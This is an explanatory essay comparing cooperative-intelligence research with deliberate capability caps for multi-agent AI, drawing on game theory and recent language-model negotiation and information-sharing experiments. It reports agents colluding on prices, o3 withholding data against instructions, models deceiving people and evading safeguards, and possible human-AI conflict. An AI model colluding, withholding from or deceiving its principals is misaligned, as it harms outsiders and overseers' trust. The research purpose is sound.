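# Strengthening cooperative intelligence or restricting capabilities in multi-agent AI

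## The two approaches and what each claims

An AI agent is a program that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and plans again. Today it is usually a large language model with supporting software. A multi-agent system is any setting where two or more agents affect one another. When agents act for different people, each can do what its user asked and the group can still produce an outcome that none of the users wanted, or one that benefits all of them but harms someone else. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. One is to make agents better at cooperating, which includes understanding each other, communicating, bargaining and keeping commitments. The other is to restrict what agents can remember, compute, see or do, so that fewer harmful patterns can arise from their interaction.

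### How a group of agents can fail

Suppose four supermarket chains share a network of refrigerated lorries, and each chain has a purchasing agent that orders stock from farms and books space on the lorries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, uses the term federated governance for arrangements like this, where several organisations put agents into one environment under agreed rules. No single firm controls the whole system, and the firms' differing incentives create new kinds of failure.

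On Monday two of the agents try to fill a lorry together. Leaving at six or at noon would work for both, but one agent reads the times in the booking system as departures and the other reads them as arrivals, so the goods turn up hours apart and two half-empty lorries set out. Before a holiday weekend, space runs short and the operator lets urgent orders go first. Each agent starts marking everything urgent, so the label no longer shows which orders are urgent, and strawberries wait on the dock behind tinned soup. Every chain loses. Meanwhile the agents, which all buy from the same farms, have learned that bidding against one another only raises prices, so they stop, which benefits the chains but reduces the farmers' income.

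Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) name each of these failures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The half-empty lorries are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to fit their choices together. The false urgency is conflict, which they define broadly as any outcome among agents with partly different goals where someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. When every party ends up worse off than it could have been, as the chains do, the conflict is a costly one. The truce over prices is collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group. It may also be an emergent behaviour, meaning one that no agent shows alone and no designer built in.

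There is some evidence for miscoordination, conflict and collusion. For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which in their set-up tell drivers to pull left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without this training. The model is old, but a more capable one would still lack information about which country's rules the other car follows. For conflict, they cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. The evidence for collusion comes from real markets. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and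 by 9% across markets with more than one seller. This is strong circumstantial evidence of collusion, and the programs involved were far simpler than today's agents.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most dealings between the chains' agents are mixed-motive interactions, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course, contrasts these with fully cooperative settings, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the others, and fully competitive settings, where whatever is good for one agent is always bad for the others. Nearly all dealings between people are also mixed-motive.

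The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this difficulty. Two of the purchasing agents, A and B, can each cooperate by marking only truly urgent orders as urgent, or defect by marking every order as urgent. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.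 A situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Neither agent has reasoned badly, so making both reason better does not obviously help.

### The case for cooperative intelligence

The best-known statement of the first approach is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). It proposes that AI research should aim directly at helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and it groups the abilities this takes into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

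Understanding means predicting what others will do, or knowing the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. Suppose A would happily share a lorry with B, and sharing is B's first choice, but A does not know this. A may take the safe option of going alone, which leaves both worse off. If A learns what B wants, they can share the lorry and avoid this loss.

Sometimes both agents know that sharing is best but still hesitate, because an agent that books the shared lorry alone bears the cost. Communication can solve this. If A announces that it will share and B believes it, sharing is the best choice for both, so A has no reason to break its promise. Communication helps much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can easily promise to mark its orders honestly and still do better by defecting.

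Resolving the dilemma requires commitment. A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. The condition matters because if A bound itself to cooperate no matter what, B would defect and get 3. A commitment device is anything that makes such a promise or threat credible, by binding later action or attaching a penalty. Examples include a legal contract and a reputation that the agent would lose by cheating.

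Institutions are external rules that govern what agents may see, report, agree to and do. Dafoe and colleagues use the word more broadly to include informal norms and conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. If the lorry operator imposes a fine worth more than 1 for each false claim of urgency, a defector gets less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against another defector, so honest marking is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

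In 2020, the argument against expecting cooperative skills to emerge as AI gets smarter rested on what researchers had been studying. The field's most famous successes were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy in such a game is guaranteed a certain result against any opponent, so it can become very strong without learning anything about partners. Dafoe and colleagues also found that, of the references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, roughly 10 to 15% went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics. Yet purely conflicting interests are rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

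In *Cooperative AI* (2021), a comment in *Nature*, Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield and others asked scientists to rethink AI as deeply social. According to the summary in the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that work on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect, so researchers have to pursue it directly.

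That prediction has held up only in part. Language models arrived with much of the communicative ability that these researchers thought somebody would have to build. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as general abilities improve, though they think it may still do damage in the near term. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' incentives work against the outcome people want and more capable agents may make that outcome worse. So the case for separate work on cooperation looks strongest in mixed-motive settings. But even where agents share a task, general ability has not always carried over. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The result concerns the models of that time, but it does show that agents can be good at a task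 without being good at sharing it.

Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that agents with more cooperative intelligence should be less prone to conflict and failed bargains. He was less sure about the *Nature* comment's preferred method of producing it, which was to let many agents learn by trial and error alongside each other. He thought it might work better to train a large language model first and then tune it on human judgments of cooperative behaviour.

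### Skill and willingness

Cooperative intelligence is skill at finding and sustaining outcomes that benefit everyone involved. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable by adapting a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The adapted definition adds a wide range of partners and counts only goals that represent mutual gains. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself but fails with strangers would score poorly.

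Cooperative skill is different from a cooperative disposition, which is the willingness to use that skill for joint benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that understands its partner perfectly may use that understanding to choose when to defect. An agent with plenty of goodwill but no judgment cooperates with a defector and gets a payoff of 0. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) similarly distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have what cooperation requires, such as a way to communicate, a reputation system or a commitment device. They warn that behaviour alone often does not reveal the reason for it. An agent may help a copy of itself because it cares about the group, or only because the two share a goal. The behaviour looks the same until their goals diverge, when an agent that cares about the group should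 keep helping and one that only shared a goal should stop.

Dafoe and colleagues mostly set aside whether agents are willing to cooperate. They take agents' preferences as given and leave the problem of making an agent want what its user wants to the neighbouring field of AI alignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that AI agents need not be selfish, but points out that developers have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, rather than simply friendly. A supermarket chain will soon replace an agent that collects 0 while its rival's agent collects 3. Current models' dispositions are also not very stable. Perrault and Wilder note that changing how a task is framed, or the role it suggests to the agent, can dramatically change the agent's behaviour.

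### The case for restricting capabilities

One response to uncertainty about what an agent is disposed to do is to depend less on its disposition. This is a large part of the motive behind *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026). AI developers have mostly treated limits on memory, computing power, information and access to tools as obstacles. Hyland and colleagues argue that these limits are also design choices, and that the right ones can make a system safer. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if a constraint stops it from achieving all of them perfectly or without cost. A calculator, for example, is as good as anything at arithmetic but bounded at proving theorems. Every real agent is bounded in some respect, so the proposal concerns bounds that are chosen deliberately. A capability cap is a deliberate limit on an agent's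 information, memory, computation, permissions or available actions.

Hyland and colleagues worry about concentrating abilities in a single advanced model, which may plan, write code, read private data and send messages. They cite evidence that such models can pursue goals covertly, deceive people and get round safeguards. Many harms need several of these abilities at once. If designers divide the abilities among agents with narrow roles and control what passes between them, a harmful act has to cross a boundary where somebody can see or block it. Hyland and colleagues accept that this gives less general capability for the same computing power, but they think the tradeoff is well worth making.

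Dafoe and colleagues start from several parties with their own interests and look for joint gains, whereas Hyland and colleagues start from the danger of one very broad system and look for a safer way to get the same work done, although they allow that different owners may control the parts. A cap can still directly affect a social dilemma. If the lorry operator removes the "urgent" button for both A and B, neither can defect, and the only remaining outcome gives each 2 (or somewhat less, since real emergencies now wait their turn as well). If A's owner removes the button from A alone, B defects and A gets 0, so a restriction that works when it covers everyone can hurt a firm that adopts it alone.

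### Where the approaches overlap

Both groups acknowledge that their own proposals carry risks. Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the harm that cooperative skill can do through collusion, the exclusion of outsiders and more effective threats. They hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill leave people better off on the whole. Hyland and colleagues list four risks of their own design. Narrow agents may fail to coordinate, pass forbidden information through permitted channels, collude, or delegate to one another in ways that reassemble a dangerous capability none of them has alone. They also do not claim that bounded systems are always preferable to a single broad one. Both groups name collusion as a risk, but cooperative skill is meant to remedy the first risk Hyland and colleagues list, the failure to coordinate.

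The remedies also overlap. Dafoe and colleagues describe a commitment device that removes some of an agent's own options, as when an invading force burns its boats. Whether this restriction counts as a commitment or a cap depends largely on who chose it and whether the other side can see it. An operator's rule that nobody may mark more than three orders a day as urgent is both an institution and a cap. Hyland and colleagues include voting, bargaining, markets and reputation among the mechanisms that a system of bounded agents could use.

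One network can use both approaches. The lorry operator could give the chains' agents a binding way to swap space and also hide each chain's bids to the farms from the other three chains, which should make the truce over prices harder to keep up. But the two measures can conflict. A chain's bids are a good clue to what it will need to ship, so an agent that cannot see them has less information when proposing a swap the other side would accept.

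## Why capable agents reach outcomes that none of them wants

The right remedy for a failure of cooperation depends on its cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents defect because neither can commit to cooperating. But agents also end up in conflict when they can talk and bargain and both know in advance that fighting will harm them, which is harder to explain. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in the case of war, and AI researchers have borrowed their answers.

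### The puzzle

War destroys things that the two sides could have kept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders do not avoid this loss by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. He thought most of the usual explanations did not address this question. Even if each side expects to gain more from a war than it will lose, that does not explain why they fight, because there may still be a settlement that both would prefer.

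Suppose the agents of two supermarket chains, A and B, both want a cold store that is worth 100 to either chain. They can agree to divide it or fight a bidding war that costs each side 10 and gives the winner the whole store. A has a 0.6 chance of winning. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B gets 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is better for both, so A's share can be anything between 50 and 70.

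The width of that range, 20, is the sum of the two costs. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Both would then rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. Such deals exist as long as fighting costs something.

The result needs a few assumptions. Neither side can be so fond of gambling that it prefers a coin toss for everything to half for certain, and it must be possible to divide the prize. Fearon thought these were mild. If the store can't be split, one chain can take it and pay the other, or they can draw lots. Fearon cites evidence that mafia dons used lotteries to share out construction contracts and so avoided wars between families. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a more elaborate lottery, in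 which both sides trust a simulator of the conflict and let one run of it decide. A would still get the store 60% of the time, and nobody would pay the 10. The loser has to honour the draw, so settling who gets an indivisible prize this way depends on the sides keeping their promises.

If there is always a better deal, something must stop rational parties from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon gave two main explanations. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applied these explanations to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and added miscoordination. Clifton argues that, except in a few implausible cases, these three account for every damaging conflict between agents that choose whatever does best on average, judged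 by their own preferences. A fourth possibility is that an agent's preferences mean it loses little from conflict or is even attracted to it.

### Private information

Suppose A does not know how much money B can spend on a bidding war. If B is weak, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, as before. If B is strong, A's chance is 0.3, so a strong B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and A expects 30 − 10 = 20. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

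A has two sensible offers. It can keep 40 and leave B 60, which B will accept whether it is weak or strong. Or it can keep 70 and leave B 30, which only a weak B will accept. (An agent that is exactly indifferent accepts.) If A thinks B is weak with probability q, the tough offer is worth

70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q

to A on average. That is more than 40 whenever q is above 0.4. If A thinks the two cases equally likely, it expects 45 from the tough offer, so it makes that offer, and half the time there is a fight. A has not made a mistake. It took a good bet, and good bets sometimes lose.

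A can't learn B's strength by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be strong, to get 60 instead of 30. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon proved that in a bargaining game of this kind, announcements that require no sacrifice do not change the risk of war. In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary dismissed such statements as "blustering". An announcement is more credible if it requires a sacrifice that a weak party would not want to make. But for states, such sacrifices are things like mobilising an army, which can themselves bring war closer.

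Verified disclosure prevents the fight. If B can open its accounts to A, then A offers a weak B 30 and a strong B 60, and both accept. With the two cases equally likely, A's average payoff rises from 45 to 55. B gains nothing, because A's final offer gives it only what it could get by fighting, so A may have to offer a strong B slightly more to persuade it to open its accounts.

The agents here mainly lack a means of proof. More skill would help somewhat, because an agent that reads the market well might work out B's strength from other evidence, but a more skilled B would also be better at looking strong.

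Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make all parties disclose it. As Clifton explains, the strongest parties disclose first because this gets them better terms. Silence then suggests that a party is not one of the strongest, so the next strongest also have a reason to disclose, and so on down. Game theorists call this unraveling. It can fail when the proof would reveal information that an opponent could use. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

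### A limit on bargaining skill

Private information also wastes value in ordinary trade, where nobody makes threats. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other. They proved that no bargaining rules can make the object change hands every time the buyer values it more if each party plays the strategy that is best for it, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. This result holds if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible.

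The size of the loss depends on the case. If each party's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then under the best possible rules the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. In a simple game that achieves this, both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller's best strategy is to ask for two thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer's is to offer two thirds of its value plus about 8. So a seller who values a place on a lorry at 40 asks for 52, a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48, and they miss a gain of 20. Across all possible pairs, missed trades lose about 16% of the available gains.

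This is the clearest case of a loss that more skill cannot remove. Both parties already bargain as well as anyone could, and the 16% loss remains. A lorry operator could make up the loss with a subsidy, but would have to pay at least 17 per encounter, which is as much as all the trades are worth on average.

The theorem doesn't cover every case, though. The problem can vanish when there are only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. They also assume that neither party can prove its value to the other, so the theorem would not apply to agents that could do so by sharing verified records.

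### Promises that do not bind

Suppose instead that both agents know all the relevant facts, and A's chance of winning is again 0.6. The owner will not divide the store until spring, and by then B will have new funds that reduce A's chance to 0.2. In spring B could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will concede at most 30. A attacks today because it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting now.

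Both lose by fighting, since each would do better if they agreed now that A would get 55 and B 45. B would happily promise that split, but A knows that B will be better off breaking the promise once spring comes. Fearon points out that A attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept then, not because it expects B to attack later.

A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize. If its chance fell only to 0.45, B would still be willing to concede up to 55 in spring, so the two could reach a deal that B would have reason to keep.

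A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem even if nothing changes over time. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it moves first and a 0.45 chance if B does. A then needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 45 to leave A alone. Together they need 110, but the prize is only 100. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back.

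Both agents in these examples are skilled, but they lack a commitment device or an institution that would enforce the deal. Companies usually have contracts and courts for this, which is an important difference between supermarket chains and states. If B can sign an agreement today that will still bind it in spring, A has no reason to attack.

The other solution is for B not to become so strong. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that in classical European diplomacy a state that acquired territory was expected to let its rivals acquire some too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems. AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps, so any bargain struck today could soon look bad to one side. Goldstein therefore proposes capping their growth. This argument for restriction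 applies even if the restricted agent is well behaved and competent, but it requires that the other side can see the cap will hold.

### Disclosure with conditions

B may refuse to prove its strength even when it can. For example, the accounts that show how much money it has may also show which of its suppliers A could lure away. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse a military version. A country could let inspectors see that its army is strong, but they would also discover its weak point, which the other side could exploit in a sneak attack. In their example, the strong country keeps the inspectors out and there is a war. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general difficulty that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it.

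In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each party commits to a device, such as a computer program, that determines what that party reveals and does. B's device opens the accounts to A only if A's device would disclose in return and is bound to carry out A's part of an agreed settlement. Otherwise, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A. Any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided it gives each party at least as much as that party could get while the others punished it. This includes outcomes that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out. The parties no longer need an incentive to report their values honestly, because the devices verify those values.

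Our devices could get stuck, with mine waiting to see what yours does while yours waits for mine. Programs can escape this by simulating each other and, with some small probability, cooperating without checking further, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton's poster on the same work, suggests keeping an agent's private information in a separate module from its commitments. It also suggests a secure simulator in which AI systems could check each other's code without leaking anything they were not authorised to share.

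DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their scheme as an ideal standard, and say that current systems lack the transparency and powers of commitment it requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different developers' versions may not work together. A supermarket chain would probably not let a rival read its purchasing agent's code, but it might well let an auditor read its accounts and report only the words "strong" or "weak". The advantage of DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme is that it could work without such an auditor, but parties that have one can get much of the benefit far more easily.

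### Failing to settle on the same deal

Even with full information and binding contracts, A and B still have to agree on one split between 50 and 70. A may hold out for 65 while B refuses to concede more than 55, each thinking the other will probably give way. If both are wrong, they fight. Fearon mostly set this possibility aside and doubted that two states would have much trouble coordinating if that were their only problem. Clifton does not assume that rational agents will coordinate, because each may be acting sensibly on a mistaken guess about the other.

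DiGiovanni and Clifton separate two versions of this problem. In the first, everyone prefers the same outcome but they fail to coordinate, like two people who plan to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. Understanding and communication usually solve this, so it is fair to blame a lack of skill or of a way to talk. In the second, the agents prefer different outcomes, as A and B do when they want different splits. Talking lets each state its demand more clearly, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement over the split.

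A shared standard would help. If both agents followed the rule of dividing equally whatever a fight would have wasted, A would get 60 and the dispute would be settled. Such a rule is an institution in the broad sense, but it works only if both agents adopt it, and A will tend to prefer rules that give it more than 60. Better disclosure and stronger commitments do not remove this problem, because agents sometimes still have to commit before they know what the others have committed to, and the commitments may clash.

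### Preferences that favour conflict

So far A and B have cared only about their own shares. Now suppose B is spiteful, and minds each unit that A gets as much as it values a unit for itself. In a fight, B expects to get 30 and A expects 50, so B will accept a split only if it leaves B no more than 20 behind A. That means A can get at most 60, and the range of shares for A that both sides would accept shrinks from 50–70 to 50–60. If A is equally spiteful, it will not accept less than 60, so the only split left is 60 for A and 40 for B. The costs of fighting no longer restrain either side, because each values the other's loss as much as it minds its own equal loss.

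Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one they prefer. Clifton thinks such extreme agents are unlikely. Milder forms matter more, because a narrower range of acceptable settlements leaves less margin for error in judging an opponent, and a smaller shift in power can rule out a deal.

An AI system could acquire spiteful preferences in training. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent benefits from giving up one point to make its rival lose two. Evolutionary biologists have offered a similar explanation for spite in animals. An AI could also learn spite from people. People often wrongly assume that the other side's gain in a negotiation must be their own loss, and a system that learns from their behaviour might mistakenly conclude that they enjoy the other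 side losing.

This cause is the agent's disposition rather than a lack of skill or technology, and making a spiteful agent more capable would probably make things worse. A contract can still limit what the agent does, but changing the training that produced the spite is the more direct remedy.

### How often is skill the problem?

Advocates of cooperative intelligence sometimes suggest that agents often come into conflict because they are not competent enough. The list of causes cannot confirm or refute this, because it explains only how rational agents can come into conflict, which leaves out blunders, and it does not show how often each cause is at work. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

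Fearon himself conceded a good deal to the competence view. If leaders reasoned as the theory supposes, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, although leaders often revised their view of how willing the rival was to fight. He concluded that limits on people's reasoning might explain more of their disagreements about relative power than secret information does.

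AI agents are easier to study because researchers can repeat the same negotiation thousands of times and compare the results with what rational agents would do. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest group of models captured 91.0% of the available gains, and the strongest captured 98.9%. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

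This is good evidence that skill matters for avoiding blunders such as signing a losing contract. But private information had little chance to do damage in this particular game, because rational agents would have captured practically all the gains. Skill also didn't reduce delay. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average to settle and the weakest took 2.75, whereas a rational pair would have taken 1.25. If each round reduces the gains by as much as the models were told, both groups kept only about 65% of them, compared with 96% for the rational pair, and the stronger models' better deals did not make up for the extra time they spent bargaining. Liang and Xu treat that 65% figure as a stress test, since a round of bargaining between language models takes only seconds.

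*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which the buyer and the seller each kept secret the worst price they would accept. The most successful of the five models opened with aggressive offers and then conceded gradually. It closed the most deals and got the best terms. The most accommodating model conceded quickly and, as a buyer, did worst on both counts. Skill therefore mattered a lot, but even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. Bergemann and colleagues connect this with the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit, which is plausible, but a missed deal looks the same whether the cause is that limit or a poorly judged offer.

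The case for blaming a lack of skill is strongest when agents share a goal. *CooperBench* found that its coding agents failed because they communicated important information poorly, misjudged what their partners were doing, and didn't keep their promises. Unlike B in spring, these agents gained nothing by breaking their word, so a binding contract would not have helped them much.

For the models tested so far, "often" seems fair for shared tasks and for routine trade between weaker models. It is much less well supported for strong agents with opposed interests, which have more to gain from bluffing or breaking a deal. Greater capability will not necessarily bring the missing technology in time, either. Clifton points out that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or build successors bound to keep a treaty. In that period, they might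 be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment. Even systems that could make themselves more transparent might delay doing so if the work was slow and a rival could use the time to get ahead.

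## Testing whether agents lack skill, willingness or information

An operator can't tell from a half-empty lorry why two purchasing agents failed to share it. One agent may have misread the timetable, preferred not to share, or never learned that the other chain had goods to send. The right remedy depends on the cause. Paying agents to share, for example, won't help if one of them misread the timetable. The operator therefore has to find the cause first, and the best way to do that is to change one thing at a time and see whether the results improve.

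### Ten agents that lose nothing by sharing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses an imaginary company of ten agents to test whether they lack skill, willingness or information. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as department budgets and regional sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. The game lasts twenty rounds, and on its turn in each round an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. It earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then gets a new one.

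An agent loses nothing by sharing a piece, because it keeps a copy. It gains nothing either, but the instructions tell every agent to maximise the whole company's revenue and to cooperate with the others. The game is much easier than the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains 1 by defecting, because withholding a piece brings an agent no gain. The theoretical causes of conflict, such as non-binding promises, also give it no reason to withhold.

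The best policy is simple. An agent asks every holder for each piece it lacks, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it has all four pieces. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight language models from 2025, using the same model for all ten agents in each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79% of the program's total. o3-mini reached 50%, while o3, a stronger model from the same company, reached only 17%. General ability did not predict the result, though eight models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship.

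To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. An agent that does badly when software makes the requests is probably withholding information, and one that does badly when software answers them is probably not competent at the rest of the job.

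o3 rose from 17% to 95% when sharing was automated, but got only 15% when requests were automated. So it could ask and submit almost perfectly, but did badly when it also had to share. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini followed the same pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that all three failed to cooperate rather than misunderstood the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86% with requests automated and only 26% with sharing automated, so it shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

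### How well does "unwilling" fit?

The label is well supported for o3. The agents wrote private thoughts before each move, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the company charged for anything.

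Even so, withholding was only part of o3's problem. In the original game, it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all four pieces. If it had submitted the rest, it would have finished roughly 77 tasks instead of 34, still only 38% of the program's total.

The label fits o3-mini much less well. Phrases about withholding appeared in only 0.1% of its thoughts, and it answered 95% of requests in the original game. Its result also fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests. If unwillingness were the cause, automation might not help, but it should not lower the result this much, because an agent that refuses to share should refuse automated requests about as often as ordinary ones.

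Another possible explanation is that the agents received so many messages that they neglected their own tasks. When requests were automated, the software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round. Under this setup, o3-mini submitted 61% of the tasks it could and GPT-5-mini 71%, down from 95% for each in the original game. A refusal to share would not explain why they failed to submit tasks that were ready. If so, the test made a lack of skill look like a lack of willingness. Sending each automated request to only one holder would be an easy way to check whether the volume of messages caused the drop.

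### Do the remedies match the causes?

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol for agents to request everything they needed, send information to whoever asked for it, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully shared, a tenth of what a task was worth. The third hid the board showing every agent's earnings, in case the agents were trying to beat each other. They report that the protocol helps models limited by competence and that the payment helps models limited by cooperation.

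The table shows each model's output as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Original game | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Protocol | Payment | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
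| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

o3 behaves as the theory predicts. The payment nearly tripled its output, and the protocol helped it much less. But GPT-5-mini, which the automation test marks as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the payment. Yadav and colleagues in fact count it among the uncooperative models when they discuss automation and among the models limited by competence when they discuss the protocol. o3-mini gained about the same from all three remedies. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model that shares but can't do the rest of the job, and the protocol raised it only from 30% to 37%.

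One problem is that each remedy does more than one thing. The protocol includes an order to share, so it may work on an agent's willingness as well as its skill. The payment also signals that sharing matters. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenue board, they also removed public system messages and the agents' records of their earlier thoughts, so any improvement might have come from the agents having less to read. An operator who finds that a remedy works can keep it, but its success is weaker evidence about the cause than the theory suggests.

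For seven of the eight models, automating one side of the exchange beat all three remedies. If sharing really has no downside, the operator can leave the automation on. Automated sharing is a capability cap because it stops agents from withholding information, and it helped o3 far more than rewarding good behaviour did. The supermarket chains would not let software share everything they know, but they might well let it share departure times and spare lorry space.

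### When nobody has all the facts

The directory in that experiment told every agent where to find what it needed. Often nobody knows where the necessary information is, and the group can fail because the facts never come together in one place. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) asks when a failing group needs a stronger model and when it needs better rules for routing and checking information.

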